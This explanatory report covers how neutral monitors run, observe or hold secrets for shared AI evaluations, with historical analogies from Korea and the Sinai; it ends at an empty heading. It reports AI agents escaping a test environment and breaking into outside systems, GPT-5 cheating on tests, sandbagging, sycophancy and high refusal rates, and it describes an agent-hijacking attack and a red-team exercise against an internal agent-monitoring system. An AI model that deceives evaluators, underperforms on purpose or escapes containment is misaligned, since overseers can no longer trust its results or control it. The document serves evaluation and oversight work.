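# Neutral monitors for shared AI evaluations

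## What a neutral monitor does and what each party wants kept secret

In AI testing, a neutral monitor is a party that competing developers (the companies that build the AI systems under test) all accept to run, observe or safeguard a shared evaluation. Developers look for one when they want to be evaluated on equal terms but will not let a rival do the measuring. Hostile states have long used go-betweens to inspect weapons and patrol buffer zones, and competing manufacturers share test centres. The practice is new in AI. In an early case, in February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents inside the leading companies would escape their operators' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

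### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and grades its responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, covers most of the vocabulary a newcomer needs. Test items are the individual questions or problems. The protocol is the full set of procedures, from the wording of prompts to the grading of outputs. Inference settings govern how the model produces its answers, such as how much it may reason first. Evaluation software sends the items to the model, handles errors and logs the exchange. Scoring can involve matching answers against an answer key or having a second model grade free-form answers against a rubric.

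The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, maintains FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics whose hardest part has 43 problems, two of them public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may think at length and run Python code, and it submits each answer as a short program. It may use up to one million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, but the software forces it to submit once it has used 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Different choices for these numbers could have produced different scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI also corrected errors in 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. Outsiders had little chance of spotting the errors because nearly all the problems are private.

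The monitor's last task is to report the result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model version and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest, none of which a percentage alone provides.

### Why developers' own scores fall short

Developers usually publish their test results in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. Details of how they reached those results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Fuller disclosure would help, but it would not make the scores comparable, because the software around the model affects the result. This software, which researchers call the harness, assembles the model's input, passes on the model's requests to use tools, and controls when to retry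 or stop.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Six leading models differed by 4.9 points when all of them used the standard harness, so changing the harness changed one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and to models of similar strength. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports a related problem in short, four-option multiple-choice tests, where the order of the top two models varied across 24 configurations. That study could not include the leading proprietary models, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

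Reported scores can differ without anyone acting in bad faith. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open model, lists two scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a test called Multi-challenge, 58.29 from an NVIDIA report and 45.34 from the test owner's leaderboard. NVIDIA had no obvious reason to inflate the score of another company's model.

Selective reporting is harder to excuse. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which one leading developer tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. This is misleading because chance alone can inflate the top score. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true level.

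A monitor that counts every attempt can stop that kind of selection, but it cannot make the choice of harness neutral, since any single harness will suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues accept either fixing one harness for everybody and disclosing it, or testing every model under several harnesses and reporting how much the scores move. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that graders should apply the same criteria to every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. Developers who appoint a monitor therefore have to agree beforehand whether they want a standard set-up or each model at its best.

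### Operator, observer and custodian

A neutral monitor can take three roles. One is the operator, which runs the test itself. The US standards agency NIST does this in a programme it launched in July 2026, running volunteers' models on unreleased data. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026) describes the agency's role as that of a "neutral 3rd party".

An observer watches or checks a test that someone else runs. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Embedded evaluators are observers who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic is giving a METR team this kind of access.

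A custodian holds secret material, such as test questions, for the other parties. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, but that Epoch AI agreed to withhold the solutions to a set of 50.

One organisation often fills two roles. Epoch AI also runs models on FrontierMath, and NIST holds the datasets on which it tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, its programme has separate tracks for data suppliers and model suppliers, and the agency protects both kinds of submission as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. Combining roles saves trouble but puts more secrets in one place, so a single careless or biased monitor can do more harm.

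The FrontierMath arrangement has its own weakness. OpenAI receives the statements of the 50 problems and could try to work out the answers. For the rest of the commissioned problems, it also has the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know of these terms. Even if Epoch AI ran the test honestly, a rival of OpenAI would have reason to discount scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds.

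### What each party protects

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the fullest account of what each party wants kept secret. It covers one developer and one outside evaluator. The table mostly follows its lists, but the entry for the developer's inference code comes from Trask and colleagues. The last row is an addition for the case where several developers share a monitor.

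| Who | What they protect | Why | Who has reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | They are costly to produce, and whoever copies them can run the model | Evaluators who study a model's inner workings |
| Developer | Inference code (the software that runs the model), architecture and training methods | Competitors could adopt the improvements | Evaluators who want to explain a result |
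| Developer | Training data | It is expensive, may contain personal data and may expose the developer to copyright claims | Evaluators who check whether the model has already met the test questions |
| Developer | Unreleased abilities, and versions of the model without safeguards | They reveal plans, and a version without safeguards can do harm | Evaluators who measure the most a model can do |
| Test writer | Questions and answers | Models trained on them score too high, and some contain dangerous knowledge | Developers who want proof that the test stays within agreed limits |
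| Test writer | Methods and metrics | Developers could tune a model to the measure | Developers who want to help with the test or dispute its result |
| Rival developers | All of a developer's secrets above, plus weak results before publication | Each could gain a commercial advantage from the others' secrets | The other developers |

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let P<sub>D</sub> be what the developer wants to keep secret from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the developer. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep secret from the developer, and R<sub>D</sub> what the developer needs from the evaluator. If P<sub>D</sub> overlaps R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> overlaps R<sub>D</sub>, the problem is mutual, and neither party can get what it needs without learning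 something the other wants to keep secret.

The second overlap arises because a developer needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling confidential material securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions, even though the developer has no direct need to read them.

Bucknall and colleagues find that current practice protects the evaluator's secrets less well than the developer's. Evaluators commonly reach a proprietary model through an API, a connection to servers that the developer controls. The model's weights stay on those servers, but the developer receives every question in readable form. Some developers offer a "zero data retention" option, but an evaluator may have no way to verify that the developer deletes anything. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's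 o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the API.

Test questions are more exposed in an AI evaluation than in a school exam. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that human candidates remember little of an exam paper and rarely pass it on, whereas each API call sends the full text of a question to a machine that can store it. Evaluators could avoid this exposure by running the model on their own computers, but they would need its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the unencrypted weights of a leading model to protect a test's integrity.

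Bargaining power explains part of the imbalance. Outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Most technical proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed had the same imbalance, and several assumed that the developer would see the whole audit. The technology has advanced since their March 2025 survey. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the developer could not see the questions. Bargaining power seems to have shifted less. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with an OpenAI model before release and got four, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

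There are two reasonable objections to so much secrecy on the evaluator's side. After an early audit of one of its models by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Outsiders also have trouble trusting a test they cannot inspect. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answer keys private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does, which would address much of the second objection. The first objection remains, and a developer's help may sometimes be worth some loss of independence.

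Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the entire evaluation and tells each party only what it is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but developers must give up some control, and everyone must depend on the intermediary's honesty and competence.

### Three developers and 500 questions

Suppose developers A, B and C each have a model close to release and want to publish scores on the same test. An independent test writer has prepared 500 questions with answers. The three developers and the test writer agree on one neutral monitor, which holds the questions as custodian on condition that no developer sees them. They have not yet decided whether the monitor will also run the test or only observe it.

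A score is more precise when the test has more questions. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%. With 415 of 500 correct, also 83%, the interval narrows to roughly 80% to 86%. Even with 500 questions, the intervals overlap if A scores 83% and B scores 87%. Comparing the results question by question would usually separate them better, because both models answered the same questions. This requires both sets of graded answers, which A and B are unlikely to show each other, but the monitor can make the comparison for them.

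Three things can go wrong, and each needs a different defence. The first is leakage, where a secret reaches someone who should not have it. A's servers might log the 500 questions as they arrive, or an employee of the monitor might tell C what B's unreleased model can do.

Copying means training a model on another party's material. Contamination occurs when A adds the leaked questions to its training data, which can raise A's score without any gain in ability. In distillation, C trains its model on answers from B's model and cheaply acquires some of B's abilities. A leak does not always lead to copying, since a logged question may go unread for years. C can also copy without a leak, by training on answers collected from B's public product.

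Tampering means that the test no longer measures the real system. B might submit a different model from the one it sells, which is substitution, or a model might deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, which is sandbagging. Knowing the test method can make tampering easier, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a comparison. Software in certain cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and made the emission controls less effective when it detected no test. But tampering can succeed even when every secret is safe. If B submits a model that it never intends to sell, the monitor can keep all 500 questions secret and still publish a score that B's customers can't rely on to judge the product they will use.

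## Choosing whether the monitor runs the tests, watches them or works inside the developer

If A, B and C want only comparable scores, the monitor should run the 500 questions it already holds on all three models. But scores tell customers little about whether B's safety report is sound or what B's unreleased models do inside the company. To find that out, the monitor needs a different role. Developers have so far tried five arrangements: a central operator runs the test, a government institute runs it before release, rivals test each other, an outside party reviews tests that the developer ran, or embedded evaluators work inside the company.

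### A central operator

A central operator puts the same questions to every model under the same rules, and sees every answer and every attempt. How much more it sees depends on how it reaches the model. If developers submit their models, as suppliers do in NIST's programme, the operator controls the computer they run on and knows that one unchanged model answered all the questions. If the operator uses an API instead, it sees only the text that goes in and comes out. The developer could switch models halfway through, or put a filter in front of the model, and the operator might never notice.

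METR tried to narrow that gap when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It had an AI system read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and it exposed many cases in which the model cheated. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the replies made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But METR had to decide how far to believe OpenAI's replies about things it had no way to see.

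This work is expensive. METR, which does much other work too, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and developers also give it access and tokens. Developers who submit their weights risk a leak, although secure enclaves can reduce that risk. In return, they get scores that readers can compare, which is a central operator's main strength. The operator is less able to explain a result, because it may not know how B trained its model or what B's staff already suspect about the model.

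### A government institute before release

A government institute is also an operator, but it often gets the system earlier and has a narrower focus. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user.

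CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release and found two new security flaws. The team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

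This is OpenAI's account of a test of its own product, and companies rarely publicise collaborations that went badly. Still, the finding is specific, and a benchmark score would not have revealed it. The institute's strength is security, so it is the natural choice to test whether a model or product would help an attacker. The public pays for the institute's staff, while the developer gives up time before release and shows an outsider an unfinished system.

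The institute has to trust that the early version it receives resembles the public one, unless it tests again after release, as CAISI did. It may also be neutral only among developers in its own country. A Chinese developer would have good reason to refuse an American agency access to an unreleased model.

### Rivals testing each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models without a third party. Each ran its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both worked through APIs, and each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published separate reports on 27 August.

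Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

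Both companies published unflattering results about themselves, which counts in the exercise's favour. But the exercise did not produce a fair comparison, and Anthropic did not present it as one. The two companies used different tests. Each wrote its tests with access to its own models, and a developer's models tend to score better on a test it has already used to find and fix their faults. No outsider checked that the two companies had equal access or that each reported everything it found. A neutral monitor could have run both sets of tests on all six models and published all the results.

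Access also depended on the rival's goodwill. At the start of August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluation, but it is hard to enforce a distinction between studying a rival's model and learning how to match it.

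In 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI developer xAI, proposed that rivals test one another's models. A rival has the skill and computing power to do this well and a strong motive to find faults, but it also gains if the public thinks those faults are worse than they are. If each of n developers tests all the others, they must run n(n − 1) evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those six would need 30 evaluations to test one another, while a central operator would need six.

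An exchange takes few extra resources for two companies that already have their own tests, and it works well for checking whether a competitor's tests find faults that the developer's own tests miss. It is a poor way to rank models, and few developers would want to show a rival anything unreleased.

### Reviewing the developer's own tests

Here the developer tests its own model and writes up the results, and an outside reviewer reads them, asks questions and gives an opinion. OpenAI made the case for this in a November 2025 account of its external testing. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them further in dangerous skills to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment or experience for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method, which it considered more useful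 than having them repeat the work. METR, one of the reviewers, published details of its recommendations and of what OpenAI did about them in October 2025.

The argument is good when the experiment is expensive and the reviewers join early enough to change it. A review takes some expert time instead of another training run, and the model weights don't have to be moved.

A careful reviewer can also find serious faults by reading a developer's report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR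 also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

METR could read all of that reasoning but had much less chance of spotting what Anthropic might have left out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, but a reviewer can only ask about evidence it suspects exists. If a developer reports selectively, or tests a weaker version of the model by mistake, the write-up can look as convincing as an honest and accurate one.

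What a reviewer can find depends heavily on the documents it gets, as Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, shows. METR read the public version, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Someone with only the public version could have checked every step of its argument without discovering that it understated the acceleration.

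So a review is a good way to find out whether a conclusion follows from the evidence the developer presents. But somebody has to look at the developer's own records to check that the evidence is true and complete.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR has had two arrangements for doing so at Anthropic. They overlapped in time, but their terms differ.

The better-known example of a monitor working inside a developer began with an essay of 12 September 2026, in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down and proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data,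 legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may question them publicly if it does not reveal the withheld information.

No other evaluator has such terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

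The second arrangement started earlier and has already produced a major report. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this project as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

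METR saw far more than an outside tester would. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its report at length in his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of code written and of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. Few developers would want to commit that much staff time to several evaluators at once.

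On 5 November METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

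Inside access led METR to a higher figure than the 1.7 times Anthropic had earlier published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Access also helped METR judge weak evidence. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

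Outsiders can check much less of this than METR could. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This safety argument is serious, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

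METR itself took some things on trust. The data came from Anthropic, which withheld relevant information in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and might have changed again with more.

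Some security specialists doubt that such a small team can keep up. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while METR has six people facing an employee's volume of documents. An investigation at OpenAI supports his point about volume. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit then spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered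 significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Small teams do better with a narrow target. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI with two people. A handful of embedded evaluators can therefore find problems, but they cannot rule out others in the parts they had no time to examine.

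### What OpenAI has arranged since

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements give narrower access than METR has at Anthropic, and each organisation has its own terms.

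Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could detect it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the team can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions Apollo has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also chooses which employees the team may speak to. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

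METR will search for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, with some freedom in what it investigates. It will also check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are sufficient. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help correct faults. Its role is closer to a consultant's than to a neutral monitor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

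Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views. Von Arx's objection bears on the purpose of the arrangement, because evaluators who see only what the company has selected for them are not much better placed than an outside reviewer to notice an omission, even if they work in the company's building.

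### Matching the arrangement to the question

A, B and C need only an operator to get their scores. If customers also want to know whether the companies really use the tested models, the monitor needs some access to each company's records, which a small embedded team could get. That team needs only enough access to trace a model from test to release. More access would put secrets at risk without improving the scores.

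| Question | Arrangement | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several models does best on the same test? | Central operator | All developers accept the same rules, and the operator counts every attempt |
| Would this model or product help an attacker? | Government institute before release | Early access, enough time, and a second test of the released version |
| Do a competitor's tests find faults that ours miss? | Rivals test each other | Released models, equal access, and a ban on training with the answers |
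| Is the plan for a very costly experiment sound? | Outside review of the method | Reviewers see the plan before the experiment starts |
| Does the developer's conclusion follow from its evidence? | Outside review of the results | The unredacted report, and answers to follow-up questions |
| Is the developer overlooking or withholding a risk? | Embedded evaluators | Free contact with staff, internal records, and the right to publish conclusions |

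## How inspectors and buffer zones between hostile states are organised

METR and Apollo began work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on their present terms only in autumn 2026, so nobody yet knows how those terms will hold up in a serious dispute. Hostile states have used monitors for much longer. Their treaties and archives, some once secret, show how monitors worked in Korea, the Sinai, missile factories and Iraq, and how physicists tried to check nuclear warheads without learning how they were built.

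### Korea: two nominees from each side

The armistice of 27 July 1953 ended the fighting in Korea but not the war. Both armies withdrew two kilometres from an agreed line, leaving a demilitarised zone between them. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how both sides sent in combat troops wearing police armbands. Such disguises can make breaches hard to judge, even though a rule against entering without permission should be easy to apply because a soldier's reason for entering doesn't matter. North Korea began to fortify its checkpoints in 1959, and the agreement had no specific rule against building military installations in the zone.

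The armistice also froze each side's armaments throughout Korea, which was much harder to check. Each side could replace a worn-out tank or aircraft only with one of the same type and effectiveness, and could bring in replacements only through five named ports of entry. The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (USC US-China Institute, 1953) assigned inspection of these shipments to a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four officers. The US-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The two sides split the costs equally.

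The negotiators kept the same balance between the two pairs of countries at every level. Each inspection team had at least four officers, half from each pair. The commission could act when equal numbers from both pairs were present. A team normally reported as a whole, and a report from a single member counted as "information only". Inspectors could count weapons but had no right to examine secret designs.

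According to Jonsson, inspectors in the North had to give two hours' notice and could not see original shipping documents. At Manpo railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 and found boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. The UN Command believed weapons were entering elsewhere. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites instead of five.

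Inspections in the South went better at first, but the UN Command was careless with its reports on weapons. From April 1954 inspectors there faced restrictions similar to those in the North and could no longer see original documents, so both sides controlled what inspectors could learn.

The commission's worst failure came at Uiju airfield in North Korea. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection there, suspecting that the North had smuggled in jet fighters in containers after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members questioned the need for a visit. Smetánka, in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (2018), uses minutes from the Czech foreign ministry archives to explain why. At a secret meeting that day, a Chinese officer told the two delegations to argue with the Swedes and the Swiss to gain time. The inspectors arrived two days later and found no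 fighters in containers. The base commander refused to show them the flight log, and the four members could not agree on a report. Afterwards the Czechoslovak delegate complained to the Chinese that they had not emptied the airfield, despite having more than 46 hours to do so.

Smetánka found records of about fifty such meetings, and estimates that there were about 100 between August 1953 and June 1954.

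### Whether balanced partisanship is neutral

The Korean negotiators hoped that a commission with two members friendly to each side would be impartial. It had no fifth member to break a tie, so neither pair could outvote the other. This protected both sides from fair findings as well as unfair ones. If North Korea broke the rules, the commission could say so only with the agreement of a country that North Korea and China had nominated. A lone inspector's report had no official standing.

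The Swedes and the Swiss may have been less partisan than the Poles and the Czechoslovaks. Smetánka rejects another writer's view that they stood up for the Americans in much the same way, and there is good evidence for his position. According to a Swiss government report of 1955, the Swedes and the Swiss accepted Polish and Czechoslovak demands for stricter inspections in the South, even where these went beyond the armistice. Poland and Czechoslovakia then opposed equal strictness in the North. The United States also wanted the Swedes and the Swiss to leave the commission, but the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) records their firm decision to stay unless both sides agreed. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Czech files can't show what the Swedes and the Swiss discussed privately with the Americans.

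On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction, and did not mention its own restrictions. It said it had submitted 1,969 reports on combat material, while the North had submitted 162 that left out aircraft. The commission withdrew all its teams in June. A year later the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons. Jonsson points out that these suspensions themselves broke the armistice, because any amendment needed the agreement of both sides.

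The commission survived because both sides came to value it as a sign that the armistice still held. North Korea forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, but the Swiss Armed Forces (2023) reported that five Swiss and five Swedish officers were still stationed south of the line. Their work includes inspecting guard posts and watching military exercises in the South. Poland, Sweden and Switzerland credit the commission with a crucial role in maintaining the armistice (*2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, 2026). It may well help to keep the peace, but it has not checked the arms entering North Korea since 1956.

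If developers A, B and C each appointed one member of a monitoring body, the body would face a version of the Korean problem. A could block a finding against itself under a unanimity rule, and B and C could combine against A under a majority rule. The developers' nominees can usefully observe the monitor's work, but people whom all three accept should decide its findings.

### Sinai: American civilians in the passes

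Egypt and Israel fought in the Sinai peninsula in 1973. Two years later Israel agreed to leave the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for armoured forces across the desert, but it wanted to keep an electronic listening station there. Egypt accepted this on condition that it got its own station. Both governments then agreed that American civilians should watch the passes and check the two stations.

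The White House's *Proposal* (1975) sets out the terms. Each station could have up to 250 staff and could carry out only visual and electronic surveillance. The United States would separately run three watch stations with up to 200 civilians, and report any troop movement into the passes to Egypt, Israel and the United Nations. It could withdraw only if its staff were in danger or their role was no longer necessary, but it had to stop if both governments asked it to.

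*Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) describes how the Sinai Field Mission worked. The US Congress barred serving military and intelligence staff from operating the system, and a private contractor ran the sensors. These detected vibration, sound, metal and heat across the approaches to the Sinai passes, and staff in the watch stations identified whatever had set them off. The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic, wildlife and low-flying aircraft.

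An American official stood at the gate of each side's surveillance station day and night. About once a month, inspectors searched the whole station for prohibited weapons and counted the staff. They had no authority to assess the surveillance equipment, which both countries treated as secret. A monitor for AI evaluations could likewise check that a test computer runs only the agreed model, without studying how the model works.

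Reports of a violation could reach Egypt, Israel and the United Nations within five minutes, at the same time and in the same words. This speed helped early on, when Israeli small-arms practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed. A joint commission of the parties, chaired by a UN official, dealt with violations, so the monitors did not have to decide what should happen to an offender.

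Between February 1976 and January 1980 the mission reported 90 violations, attributing 67 to Israel, two to Egypt and the rest to unidentified aircraft or people. But the sensors in the east were close to Israeli positions, while those in the west were well away from Egyptian ones. A neutral monitor's raw counts can mislead if the monitor does not watch both sides from the same distance. According to Vannoni, mission staff recalled that both sides set off the system to test its performance and impartiality.

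The whole operation cost the United States $92.7 million. Auditors from the US Congress concluded in 1977 that surveillance mattered less than having Americans visibly present, and that technology could have replaced some of them. The mission had an easier job than the inspectors in Korea, because both governments wanted the agreement to succeed and an army crossing a mountain pass is easier to detect than a crate entering a country. Its good record is therefore only partly due to its design.

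### The force that replaced it

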